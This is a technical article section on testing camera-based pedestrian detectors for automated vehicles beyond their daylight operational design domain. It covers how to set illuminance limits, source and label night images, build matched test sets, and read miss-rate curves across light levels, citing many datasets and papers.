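The 2,000 lx limit used so far comes from a definition of daytime. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* instead derives a limit from what the vehicle must be able to detect. Its example is a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres for a car travelling at 130 km/h. In a simulator, a camera reached 204.8 metres in full sunlight but only 135.0 metres at night, so the paper excludes night from the operational design domain. Adding lidar raised the range at night to 193.4 metres, which would make that exclusion unnecessary.

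The method gives a reason for the limit, but the two measurements do not locate it. The range must fall below 150 metres at some light level between full sunlight and a night without any light source, and finding that level requires tests in between. The resulting rule is also hard to test: "The system shall not operate at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h." It does not define "nighttime", and it also seems to exclude slow driving, although the calculation concerned only the top speed.

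Engineers who build datasets must also translate such limits into image properties. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* does this for a runway detector. Experts first describe a normal landing approach with ranges for six quantities, including the aircraft's distance from its aiming point (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and its descent angle (2.2° to 3.8°). Engineers can then use these ranges and the camera's focal length to calculate where the runway may appear in the image. They translate weather into contrast and brightness, each with a permitted range and, where applicable, a distribution, and they must justify the translation. Experts also list which features should matter, including the runway's shape and main markings but not the colour of the surrounding fields.

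The paper also shows that a limit can be unrelated to the detector. The team restricted the ODD to clear daylight because its image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Nobody had measured the detector failing at dusk. A second generator later made the restriction unnecessary. If a developer's daytime limit has a similar origin, the detector's own boundary is probably somewhere else.

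### Boundaries from data

When experts cannot write down all the limits, a developer can try to compute the region from data recorded during operation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* treats each recorded set of conditions as a point and surrounds it with a zone of influence. The influence is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The zones are wide enough to bridge the gaps between points that lie close together, and narrow around isolated points.

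To decide whether new conditions belong to the ODD, the method combines the influences of all the points into one score. It subtracts each influence from 1, multiplies the results together, and subtracts the product from 1. With influences of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The new conditions are inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using records held back from the calculation, so that no more than a chosen share of similar records, such as 10%, would be wrongly excluded. If some conditions are known to be outside, the method shrinks the zones around them until their scores are low enough.

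In the paper's tests on aircraft collision avoidance, more than 99% of the samples that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of new samples that resemble the recorded ones, the method recognised only 59% of the samples inside the ODD for one system and 46% for the other. The recorded flights had not covered large areas of the ODD.

A simpler method draws the tightest convex shape around all the points, like a rubber band. It wrongly accepted 55% of the test points from a region that the researchers had cut out of the data. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% after the researchers marked the region as outside.

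The computed region is therefore cautious, but it shows where records are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If drivers often left a daytime function on after sunset, their records would add dusk to the computed ODD. If a fleet drove only in summer, the computed ODD would exclude low winter sun even if the detector handled it well. The paper acknowledges this limitation and presents the method as a supplement to expert judgement. For out-of-ODD testing, the method may be most useful for listing conditions that the experts allow but the fleet has hardly encountered.

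### When the model's boundary lies elsewhere

Both approaches usually describe the world in quantities that people have chosen. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this is the wrong place to start, because a neural network works on arrays of numbers and its real domain may have a different shape. Fog and rain are difficult for people but may not be the hardest conditions for a network, which may fail on a scene that seems harmless to people. In their example, a YOLO detector reported street art on a building as a bus. They think refining the human description would close a few gaps at considerable cost and could create false confidence. They propose probing the trained model to find its actual domain, then planning safeguards around the gaps.

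Their position paper contains no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the idea is. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) offers some support. It predicts how a detector's results on an image depend on its confidence threshold, then matches the prediction to curves from known conditions. For vehicles, it matched at most 3% of images to the wrong time of day, but for people, 46% of the images taken in cities at night were closest to the curve for motorways by day. Night was therefore a clear boundary for vehicles and a less clear one for people. Light may not be the only reason, because city and motorway scenes also differ in content.

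Drivers and regulators must be able to tell whether the function may operate, so developers still need to state its limits in human terms, not only in the model's numbers. But those limits alone should not decide which dimensions to test. Developers can start with every condition that the ODD restricts but that will still occur in the target domain, then use the sensor type to help set priorities. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared roadside lidar readings of cars and SUVs at matched positions by day and by night, and the number of laser points on a vehicle typically differed by less than 4%. Darkness hardly affects that count, so a team testing a lidar detector could put rain or fog first, whereas a team testing a camera should begin with light.

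The team can find further dimensions by examining the model's failures. If a daytime detector misses pedestrians at noon mainly under trees, where sun and shade alternate across the body, the ODD's lux limit will not capture the problem. The team would need to add patchy shade as a dimension and measure it, for example by the variation in brightness within the pedestrian's bounding box.

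## Collect and label images from outside the domain

Once a team has set the values for its test bands, it needs images for each band. It can film ordinary drives after sunset, stage scenes on a closed track, render scenes in a simulator, or alter daytime images with an algorithm.

| Source | Realism | Control | Cost | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | High with the production camera | Low, since traffic and weather vary | High per useful encounter | Drawn by hand, with gaps in the dark |
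| Staged scenes | High for light and camera, lower for behaviour | High | High, for the track, staff and repeat runs | Good, because the team placed the objects |
| Simulation | Depends on how well the software models lamps and camera | Nearly complete | Low per image once the simulator exists | Exact |
| Altered daytime images | Low for simple darkening, higher for generated night scenes | Limited to scenes someone has filmed by day | Low | Copied from the daytime image, so wrong if the algorithm moves or removes anything |

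### What each source can get wrong

Noise in dim light varies between cameras, so footage from a different camera can make the test easier or harder than real operation. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* recommends validating a system on data from the actual acquisition chain, meaning the same sensor, settings and processing as in operation.

Even with the right camera, useful encounters are scarce. To study whether pedestrians were about to cross the road, Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, filmed Amsterdam from a car for an hour at night and got 17 usable pedestrians. The researchers took another 227 from YouTube videos of five other cities, including crowded streets under bright billboards in New York, Tokyo and Hong Kong. A developer whose detector did well on such footage might conclude that it works at night, although the test covered little more than lit city centres. Unlit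 country roads, where the camera receives the least light, supply few pedestrians per hour of filming.

Staging scenes lets the team control what appears and where. *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a closed 69-acre test field in China. A person drove each route while the car recorded its position. The car then repeated the drive by itself, once by day and once by night, and software paired images taken within 5 centimetres of each other. Four reviewers removed pairs that were badly aligned or in which something had moved, leaving 9,538 of 13,811 pairs. The night drives covered 12 lighting conditions, using different combinations of street lamps and parked vehicles' lights.

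The car travelled at about 9 mph (14 km/h), partly to avoid motion blur, and the camera took fewer frames per second at night to allow longer exposures. At 50 km/h, the same exposure would produce about 3.5 times as much motion blur. These images may therefore make a detector seem better at finding parked cars than it would be at normal speed. A stationary dummy in a pale jacket would likewise make a pedestrian detector seem better than it is.

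Simulation removes the risk to people and gives exact labels. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, rendered street scenes in which the time of day could change while everything else stayed the same. However, rendered images differ from real ones in ways that range from colours to the look of buildings and people, a problem called the domain gap. Hagn added simulated lens and sensor faults and tuned them until the images resembled real ones more closely. This improved the performance of a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, by more than 7% when it was transferred between rendered and real images.

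A detector may miss a simulated pedestrian at night because the rendered coat looks artificial, and the tester may wrongly blame the darkness. To check for this, the team can render the same scene at noon. If the detector still misses the pedestrian, darkness is not the cause. The detector may also succeed at night only because the simulator adds too little noise. The team needs some real night images for comparison to check for that.

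Simply darkening a daytime image leaves it with too little noise. A camera pixel counts photons, and the random variation in the count is roughly the square root of the count. Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian's coat collects 10,000 photons by day. The variation is about 100, or 1% of the signal. In light a hundred times dimmer, the pixel collects 100 photons with a variation of about 10, or 10%. An algorithm that divides the daytime image by 100 also divides the noise by 100, so the noise stays at 1% of the signal. The darkened image also lacks the motion blur of a longer exposure. The missing noise matters because, in Hagn's tests, a segmentation model became less accurate as noise increased.

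A daytime image darkened to simulate night still contains shadows cast by the sun. It also lacks headlight beams, which may light a pedestrian's legs and leave the face dark. A tester who gets a good result on such images might conclude that the detector works at night, even though the test covered only low pixel values.

Generative models can add lamps, reflections and a black sky to an image, but they may also change the people in it. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, warn that day-to-night translation can distort, move or remove small pedestrians while the daytime label stays in place. A test could then record a missed detection where the image shows no pedestrian. They reduce this problem by training their generator with a detector-guided penalty for changing or removing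 pedestrians.

The method is meant for training, where generated images lowered one detector's miss rate on night images from 20% to 16%, compared with 14% after training on the full set of real night images. The generated images would probably be too easy as test data, however, because the penalty favours pedestrians that a detector can still find.

### Labelling people whom nobody can see

If annotators work only from the test camera's images, they cannot label people they cannot see in them, so the measured miss rate can be too low. Suppose a car passes 100 pedestrians on dark roads and the annotators find 80 of them. The detector reports 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The measured miss rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, but the detector missed 28 of the 100 pedestrians, or 28%.

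The problem is worse if a detector draws the boxes. For NightSteps, Takken and You used the YOLOv8 detector with a confidence threshold of 0.35, and they kept only stretches of video in which pedestrians were clearly visible. That is reasonable for predicting whether someone will cross, but a test for missed pedestrians needs the ones who are hard to see. In a sample of the data, one pedestrian has a box in frames 222, 226 and 230 but none in the frames between. If a better detector found this person in frame 224, the test would count the detection as a false alarm.

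Annotators therefore need information that the test image does not contain. For *ACDC*, a dataset of Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove every route again in clear daylight and matched the images by GPS. Annotators first labelled the night image by itself and left blank anything they could not identify with certainty. They then used the daytime image and the night video to fill the gaps and correct mistakes. The team marked every region whose label changed in this second stage as invalid, meaning that it could not be identified from the night image alone.

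Invalid regions can be large. In Dark Zurich, a night dataset that the same group had built earlier and labelled in a similar way, about 21% of labelled pixels were invalid (56.7 million of 272.2 million), according to *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019). Careful labelling is also slow. An ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average to label, though drawing boxes around pedestrians would take much less time than assigning a class to every pixel.

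A daytime view reveals kerbs, walls and trees, but not a pedestrian who was there only at night. For people, the reference has to come from the same drive:

- **Later frames.** A pedestrian who is invisible at 60 metres may be obvious at 20. Annotators can follow the person backwards through the video and mark the earlier frames. This fails if the person walks away before the car gets close.
- **Lidar.** Darkness hardly affects it, but at long range only a few laser points may land on a person, and Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, list missed small objects as a known weakness.
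- **A thermal camera.** It records body heat, which stands out well on a cold night and less well on a warm evening. Like lidar, it needs careful calibration so that a position in its image corresponds to the right place in the test image.
- **Staged positions.** If a volunteer or dummy stands on a surveyed mark, the team can calculate where the box belongs even in a completely black image.

The team should keep the people found only through such a reference and mark them as not visible in the test image. In the example above, the 10% miss rate among visible pedestrians measures how well the detector uses the image, while the 28% rate among all pedestrians reflects the danger on the road, because a car can hit a person its camera has not recorded. If the team deleted the 20 invisible people as unfair to the detector, the dataset would make the darkest roads look safer than they are.

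Darkness also makes the edges of objects uncertain. *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (Saralajew, Ohnemus et al., 2021) compared boxes that several experts drew around the same lights. The median intersection over union was 52.0% for headlights and 59.4% for reflections, so many of the boxes would not have matched under the usual threshold of 0.5. The researchers marked lights with points instead. Pedestrians have clearer outlines than patches of glare, but where blur or glare hides the outline, testers can accept a lower overlap, as long as they use the same rule for the daytime images.

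Annotators can also make errors out of habit when they work through hundreds of nearly identical black frames. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* recommends giving images to annotators in random order, recording who labelled each one and having ambiguous images labelled by hand.

### What public datasets offer

BDD100K is a large collection of American driving videos and images, with the images tagged by time of day. Sakaridis and colleagues report that about 40% of the images in its object-detection set show night. According to the 2019 paper on Dark Zurich, the segmentation set has only 345 night images, and about 70% of those contain severe labelling errors. A tag such as "night" does not distinguish a bright avenue from an unlit lane, so testers would still have to sort the images.

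*Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) describes Dark Zurich, which covers the transition from day to night. The team drove the same laps through the city by day, at twilight and at night. However, the 2,920 twilight images have no labels, and only 201 night images have detailed ones. ACDC includes only the parts of each recording in which the adverse condition was intense, so it offers little for testing in light conditions just beyond a daylight limit.

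Two other datasets focus on pedestrians. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes NightOwls as a dataset specifically for detecting pedestrians at night. NightOwls has no daytime images for comparison. EuroCity Persons, which George and colleagues used, covers both day and night but has far more labelled images from the day.

WildDash includes negative test cases, images on which an algorithm is expected to fail. Where people cannot make out a region, its scoring accepts "invalid" as a correct answer, along with the true class if that is known. A model could exploit this rule by labelling everything invalid, so the scoring for Dark Zurich also penalises a model that labels a region invalid when people can identify it. A team testing a daytime function can apply the same idea by including nearly black frames, which the monitor should flag. The set also needs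 clear frames, which it should not flag.

DarkDriving and NightSteps are both from 2026. NVIDIA released a much larger dataset in 2025, with about 1,700 hours of driving in Europe and North America in varied weather and light. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) found no object classes available for it when they wrote *Towards Safer Cities*, so a tester would have to add labels. MUSES has 2,500 labelled images from different weather and times of day, recorded together with lidar and radar, so it is useful for practising the labelling methods described above. IDD-AW, a dataset of unstructured roads from the Indian institute IIIT, includes near-infrared images alongside its low-light scenes.

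| Dataset | Night or twilight content | Labels | Main gap for testing a daytime pedestrian detector | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | About 40% of the detection images | Boxes, time-of-day tags | No matched daytime views | Sakaridis and colleagues |
| Dark Zurich | 2,416 night and 2,920 twilight images without labels, 201 labelled night images | Pixel classes, invalid regions | Few labelled images, none at twilight | Sakaridis and colleagues |
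| ACDC | 1,006 night images | Pixel classes, invalid regions | Little near the boundary | Sakaridis and colleagues |
| WildDash (as of 2021) | 13 night images | Pixel classes | Very few night scenes | Sakaridis and colleagues |
| Provident Vehicle Detection at Night | 59,746 grey images from 346 rural scenes | Points on vehicles, headlights and reflections | No pedestrian labels | Saralajew and colleagues |
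| DarkDriving | 9,538 day-night pairs | Boxes around cars | No pedestrian labels | Wang and colleagues |
| NightSteps | 244 pedestrians in six cities | Boxes from YOLOv8, crossing labels by hand | Omits people the detector missed | Takken and You |

None of these sets combines labelled pedestrians, matched daytime views and a measured light level, and none comes from the developer's own camera. They are useful for rehearsing the test and for a first estimate of where the detector weakens, but the developer will have to record the final set, especially for dusk. Public data can also disappear, so a team that relies on a public set should keep its own copy. Nighttime Driving contained 35,000 images sorted into day, three stages of twilight and night, but the survey reports that the official link no longer works and that only 50 labelled night images remain accessible.

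### Building a set that supports a comparison

**Each comparison should change only one condition.** If the night images come from country roads and the daytime images from a city, a difference in miss rate could be due to the roads, the pedestrians' clothing or their distance rather than the darkness. Each out-of-ODD scene should have a matched control inside the ODD, with the same street, camera, speed and distance, and preferably the same volunteer in the same coat. Combinations such as dusk with rain need a control for each condition alone.

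Small differences in equipment can make matched images less comparable. For ACDC, the camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in normal conditions but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A comparison of rain with day therefore includes the effect of the glass, though a comparison of night with day does not.

Kroth and colleagues note that datasets rarely include exact environmental conditions, and that weather services can later supply only a rough estimate. The team should therefore log its light readings and the sun's direction relative to the camera for every scene during the drive.

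The definition of night in NightSteps shows what can go wrong without such a log. Takken and You define night as starting one hour after sunset and equate this with the sun being 18° below the horizon. However, they filmed in Amsterdam between 10:30 and 11:30 pm on 14 May, when the sun was only about 8° to 14° below the horizon. The error hardly matters under street lamps, but on an unlit road the same rule would put twilight scenes in the night band.

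**All frames from one drive should go in the same split.** Abbaspour and colleagues describe spreading consecutive video frames across training and test sets, and reusing the same streets in both, as common violations of the independence that ISO/PAS 8800 expects of datasets. They cite research on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets revisit the same places. When researchers separated the sets by location, the measured performance of mapping software dropped significantly.

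ACDC avoids both problems. Its images are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart within a recording, and its training, tuning and test sets come from separate areas under all weather and light conditions. Whether DarkDriving avoids them is less clear. Wang and colleagues write that they randomly split each day-night sequence pair, which could put neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets. Even if they kept sequences whole, 11 of the 23 pairs reuse routes, so the same stretch of road could appear in both.

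The matched daytime controls must stay out of training as well. If the detector has trained on the test street at noon, it will do unusually well there by day, and the drop at night will look larger than it is. Likewise, an altered image, such as a darkened copy, belongs in the same split as its original.

The team can use software to look for accidental overlap. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method based on perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code so that similar images have similar codes. But a night view of a street may get quite a different code from a daytime view of the same street, so the team should also compare GPS positions.

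Even if the test images were kept out of training, the team should check whether the detector trained on other night images. This is acceptable if the team wants to know how the production detector behaves in the dark, in which case it should test that detector as it is and report what it trained on. To learn how a detector copes with darkness it has never encountered, the team must exclude all night images from the training data.

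This second condition is hard to meet because most developers start from a model that someone else has trained on a general collection of photographs. That earlier training can change the result considerably. Wang and colleagues tested such a pretrained detector on cars in DarkDriving's night images, and its average precision was 0.316. After they trained it further on the daytime images, its precision on the night images fell to 0.166. They did not trace the cause, but a team that tested only the first version would have judged the effect of darkness on detection very differently from a team that tested only the second.

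To screen its own recordings, a team can sort the images by the sun's elevation and then look separately for tunnels and covered car parks, which are dark at any hour. Average brightness is a weaker test, because long exposures can make a night street look bright. If the data has no timestamps, someone has to inspect at least a sample of the images.

**Each image's label should include the reason it counts as outside the ODD.** For example, the label might record that the illuminance at the road was 40 lx, that the ODD's limit is 2,000 lx, that a meter on the car's roof took the reading, and that the scene met every other condition of the ODD. If the label left out the other conditions, a tester could blame darkness for a failure in a scene that was also too wet. Recording the illuminance also keeps the image usable if the developer changes the limit. If the limit falls from 2,000 lx to 1,000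 lx, a scene at 1,500 lx moves inside the ODD, and the detector must then meet its daytime requirement there.

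## Measure how detection changes across the boundary

After labelling scenes from every illuminance band, a team can run the detector on them and plot its miss rate against illuminance. The curve shows where the detector stops meeting its requirement, which may not be at the ODD boundary.

### Run one fixed detector through every band

The team first freezes the trained model, the image preprocessing, the confidence threshold and the overlap at which a box counts as correct, because changing any of them can alter the results. It then runs the same configuration on every band, from bright day to unlit night, and on the matched daytime controls.

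For each band, the team calculates a miss rate per encounter. Under the requirement used earlier, the detector misses a pedestrian if it has not reported that person in three consecutive frames before the car is within 38 metres. The team also counts false alarms per hour on roads with nobody in the car's path. It plots both against illuminance on a logarithmic axis, which gives each factor of ten the same width, and draws a horizontal line at the requirement. If the miss rate crosses that line between two bands, the team needs more scenes from the gap to locate the crossing. Each point also needs a confidence interval, because a point based on few encounters can land on the wrong side of the line by chance.

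The threshold has to stay the same in every band because the car drives with only one. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* compared a fixed threshold with one adapted to each image, using photographs of people degraded with noise, blur and simulated weather. Adapting the threshold lowered the miss rate from 48.8% to 43.4%, but false alarms per image more than doubled, from 0.148 to 0.327. A team that retuned the threshold for each band would therefore plot a flatter miss curve than the car would produce on the road. The researchers also saved every box with a score of at least 0.001. A team that does the same can calculate results for another threshold later without rerunning the detector.

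A low rate of false alarms in the dark is not always good news, since a detector that reports nothing at all raises none.

### Read the shape of the curve

The next table shows invented miss rates for three detectors. The ODD's limit is 2,000 lx, and the requirement allows a miss rate of at most 5%.

| Illuminance | Gradual decline | Sudden drop | Failure inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 10,000 lx | 2% | 2% | 3% |
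| 2,000 to 4,000 lx | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 lx | 4% | 2% | 9% |
| 100 to 1,000 lx | 8% | 2% | 14% |
| 10 to 100 lx | 17% | 3% | 22% |
| 1 to 10 lx | 35% | 51% | 40% |
| Below 1 lx | 70% | 99% | 75% |

With the gradual decline, the detector still meets its requirement just outside the ODD and fails it somewhere below 1,000 lx. The ODD limit therefore leaves a margin, so a monitor that detects dusk a few minutes late does little harm.

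With the sudden drop, the detector works as well at 200 lx as at noon, then misses most pedestrians as the light falls further. Good results just past the limit therefore don't show how it will perform in darker scenes, which a car can reach within a second by turning from a lit street into an unlit one. A wide band of light levels can also make a sudden drop look gradual. The 51% between 1 and 10 lx could be an average of 3% in the brighter half of the scenes and 99% in the darker half, so the team should divide that band further.

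In the last column, the detector already fails its requirement between 2,000 and 4,000 lx, where the developer has approved the function. Either the ODD is too broad or the detector isn't good enough for it, whatever the results in the night bands. A team that started testing at the ODD limit would have blamed the misses it found on leaving the ODD.

In practice, detection can also get worse and then improve across the range. Misses might peak in late dusk, before the street lamps come on, and fall again afterwards. Testing every band is therefore safer than a binary search, which saves time by testing the middle of the range, discarding half of it and repeating. A binary search works only if a detector that has failed at one level also fails at every worse level. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, greater severity moved the detector steadily further from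 its normal behaviour for 15 of 17 kinds of image degradation, but not for the other two.

### Sweeps with simulated weather

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) searched for the weather intensity at which detection becomes unreliable. They built on benchmarks from 2019 that test models on images artificially corrupted at a few fixed levels. These benchmarks can compare detectors but cannot locate the level at which a detector starts to fail.

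The researchers took 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, a general collection of photographs. They used software to add fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, extra brightness or darkness in steps of 2.5%, up to 100%. For each image, they recorded the lowest intensity at which the detector either reported a different class or drew a box that no longer overlapped enough with its box for the unaltered image. The average first failure coefficient is the mean of these values over all images.

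Across all seven conditions, the detector Faster R-CNN averaged 71.9%, two versions of YOLO about 43%, and Detectron2 39.6%. In fog, Faster R-CNN reached 70% and the YOLO versions about 60%. All four did much better in darkness, averaging between 88.5% and 98.8%.

The curves also differed in shape. Average confidence declined gradually as the fog thickened. In darkness it stayed high until an intensity of 90 to 95%, then collapsed to zero. In rain it fell in steps at about 40% and 60% for all the detectors at once, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software that drew the rain. A sharp step in a curve can therefore come from the test images rather than the detectors, and the best way to check is to test the detectors on real scenes with conditions near the step.

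Pettersen and Zhu's experiment gives only weak support for their inference, drawn from the darkness curve, that the detectors can work effectively at night. As they acknowledge, the intensity scale still needs calibration against physical measurements, so nobody knows what 90% darkness means in lux. Software darkening can also leave out the noise and blur of a real night image. The method compares each output with the detector's own output on the clear image, so a pedestrian the detector missed in the clear image cannot count as a failure. It also considers only the best-recognised object in each image, so the detector could miss a pedestrian at 30% darkness without affecting the result, provided it still found a large car nearby.

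The averages also make poor limits, because many images can fail below them. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70% fog. But if half the images first failed at 50% and the other half at 90%, the average would also be 70%, and a car in 70% fog would already have trouble in half of its scenes. The standard deviation can be large (25.1 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog), and Pettersen and Zhu advise taking it into account. A developer could instead set the limit at the intensity by which only a small share of images, such as 5%, have failed.

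Their other experiment shows why a team must measure the curve again after retraining. They tested four versions of a detector that finds cones for an autonomous racing car. Extra training, mostly on simulated bad weather, raised the overall average from 83.9% to 89.6%, and further training did not raise it any more. In sun flare the average rose from 65% to 92.5%, but in snow the original version scored 72.4%, higher than any later version.

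The stop-sign example from Hawkins, in which haze represents fog, compares the model's performance with a stated requirement, a mean average precision of 0.90. The model falls short of this when the haze level exceeds 0.5. People outside the development team prepared the test images, including extra ones at the extremes of each condition and some with difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

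The aim was a model at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. To compare the two, the team would have to convert a haze level of 0.5 into a visibility in metres and find out how well people detect signs at that visibility. The team also needs to break the curve down by distance, because the original requirement covers every sign within 80 metres and fog hides distant signs first. A score averaged over all signs can stay above 0.90 while detection at 75 metres is failing.

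### What real nights do to detection

Recent results on real images leave little doubt that detectors do worse at night, but the size of the difference varies with the measure. George and colleagues report log-average miss rates for EuroCity Persons. This measure averages the miss rate over thresholds ranging from strict, with few false alarms, to lenient, with many. Without adaptation to night images, one detector's rate rose from 14% by day to 20% at night, and a YOLO detector's rose from 15% to 19%. The choice of pedestrians in a test set can affect the miss rate more than the time of day does. By day alone, the first detector's rate was 4% for the benchmark's "reasonable" group, which leaves out the hardest cases, and 24% for partly hidden pedestrians.

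Training data also affect the result. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a small YOLO model trained only on daytime images had a mean average precision of 31.8% on a night-only set, and 37.9% after the researchers augmented its training data. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares clear weather, fog, rain and night, and finds detection least stable at night. In its example night scene, the detector finds a nearby vehicle but misses pedestrians and buses around it.

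*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (November 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, although it is not a day-night benchmark. The researchers ran a small YOLO detector on BDD100K to see whether their method of predicting a detector's results carries over to natural conditions. For each combination of weather and light, they drew the detector's performance curves across all thresholds and measured how far they lay from the clear-day curves. Two samples of the same condition could differ by as much as 0.44, so distances below that mean little.

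| Condition (vehicles) | Distance from clear day |
|---|---|
| Overcast, day | 0.41 |
| Snow, day | 0.42 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.43 |
| Rain, day | 0.50 |
| Snow, night | 1.77 |
| Clear, night | 1.88 |
| Rain, night | 2.36 |

For vehicles, dawn and dusk were indistinguishable from a clear day, and the large change came later. That would fit a late drop in detection, but BDD100K records only broad categories of light, so the data don't show the lux level at which the change occurs. The distance between curves also doesn't give the number of additional misses.

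The researchers also tried a threshold chosen specifically for clear nights, but it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.014. Most of the loss at night therefore did not come from good boxes with slightly low scores.

Location also affected the results. By day, the curves for city streets and motorways were 1.14 apart, while samples of the same kind of scene differed by at most 0.29. Night scenes therefore need daytime controls from the same places.

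### Who is in the night images

Night images contain fewer people. In the BDD100K images the researchers used for testing, city streets have about 2.9 labelled people per image by day and 1.1 at night. The 1,007 images of motorways at night contain only 94 labelled people.

A combined score for day and night therefore mostly reflects daytime performance. If a detector missed 20% of the people in the daytime city images and 40% in the nighttime ones, its combined miss rate would be 25%.

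Having fewer people in each image also lowers precision, even if the detector is equally good in the dark. If it finds 80% of people and raises one false alarm in every ten images, both by day and at night, then 96% of its detections are correct when there are 2.9 people per image, but only 90% when there are 1.1. Mean average precision depends on precision, so it can fall at night simply because the streets are emptier.

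Differences in size can have the opposite effect. In the training images of residential streets, 63% of labelled people were less than 32 pixels tall by day, compared with 45% at night, possibly because annotators could not see distant people in the dark. The share at least 64 pixels tall rose from 10% by day to 21% at night. Larger people are usually easier to detect, so this difference makes a detector look better at night than it is.

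An invented example shows how much the mixture can hide. A team tests its detector on 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 at night, with one image of each person. The team groups the pedestrians by distance, by whether they are in the car's path and, for those at greatest risk, by size in the image.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40 metres away | 180 of 600 (30%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
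| Within 40 metres, outside the car's path | 15 of 300 (5%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Within 40 metres, in the path, small | 3 of 30 (10%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Within 40 metres, in the path, larger | 2 of 70 (3%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| All pedestrians | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |

The overall miss rate is slightly lower at night, so a team looking only at the bottom row would pass this detector, even though it does worse at night in every group. The overall rate is lower because most people in the night set are close to the car and easier to find. If the team reweights the night results to the daytime mixture, the night miss rate becomes 29%. The detector also misses nearly half of the small pedestrians directly ahead at night, who might be children or adults partly hidden by parked cars.

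Matched scenes need no reweighting. In *MR-LiDAR*, the target vehicle's position along the road differed by at most 15 centimetres between paired day and night frames.

### Which misses matter for a collision

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues argue in *From Evaluation to Verification* that a detector may miss some distant pedestrians but must find every one who matters for safety. They tested a segmentation model on 1,196 simulated pedestrians between 2 and 120 metres away. The overlap between the predicted and true pixels fell roughly linearly with distance. On this test set, they could choose a detection criterion under which the model found every pedestrian within a given distance. All the scenes were in daylight, so a team would have to check whether the criterion still works in each darker band.

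Distance alone is a crude guide, because a faster car needs more room to stop. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews several alternatives. The most common is time-to-collision, which for a stationary pedestrian directly ahead is the distance divided by the car's speed. At 50 km/h, someone 40 metres ahead is 2.9 seconds away. Measures based on a safety distance give a cut-off directly.

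*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes its safety distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model that calculates the gap needed from speeds, reaction time and braking. The model gives the same 38 metres for a stationary pedestrian and the car assumed earlier, if the car does not speed up during the reaction time. *EPSM* (2025) also accounts for how severe the collision would be if the detector missed the object.

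These measures are useful for sorting pedestrians into groups, but they depend on predicting where people will go, and a child on the pavement can step into the road. The team should therefore keep reporting results for people outside the car's path separately.

Detectors can rank differently by average precision than by how far away they detect objects reliably. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) filmed a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track at distances from about 4 to 250 metres. They multiplied each detection's confidence by its intersection over union, then estimated how the product's mean and spread changed with distance. The reliable distance is the farthest point at which the product exceeds a chosen value with a chosen probability.

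On a rainy night, the detector DyHead had a higher average precision for the car than GLIP, another detector (0.144 against 0.133), but a shorter reliable distance (22 metres against 37). These distances are averages over many choices of value and probability, so a developer can't compare them directly with a stopping distance. The developer would first have to fix both for a particular car. Small changes in the value or probability altered one detector's reliable distance smoothly by day but made it jump on rainy nights.

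All the night runs took place in rain, so the effect of darkness is best judged against the rainy daytime runs. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, and Jiang and colleagues found that the poncho created a halo that made the dummy easier to see.

### Flashing lights and averages over time

Emergency lights can change a detector's results several times within a single encounter. *PaniCar* describes a test in which the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three detectors it dipped below 0.4. One detector, SSD, scored the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

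In footage from another camera, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded the same frequency, which links the fluctuation to the flashing.

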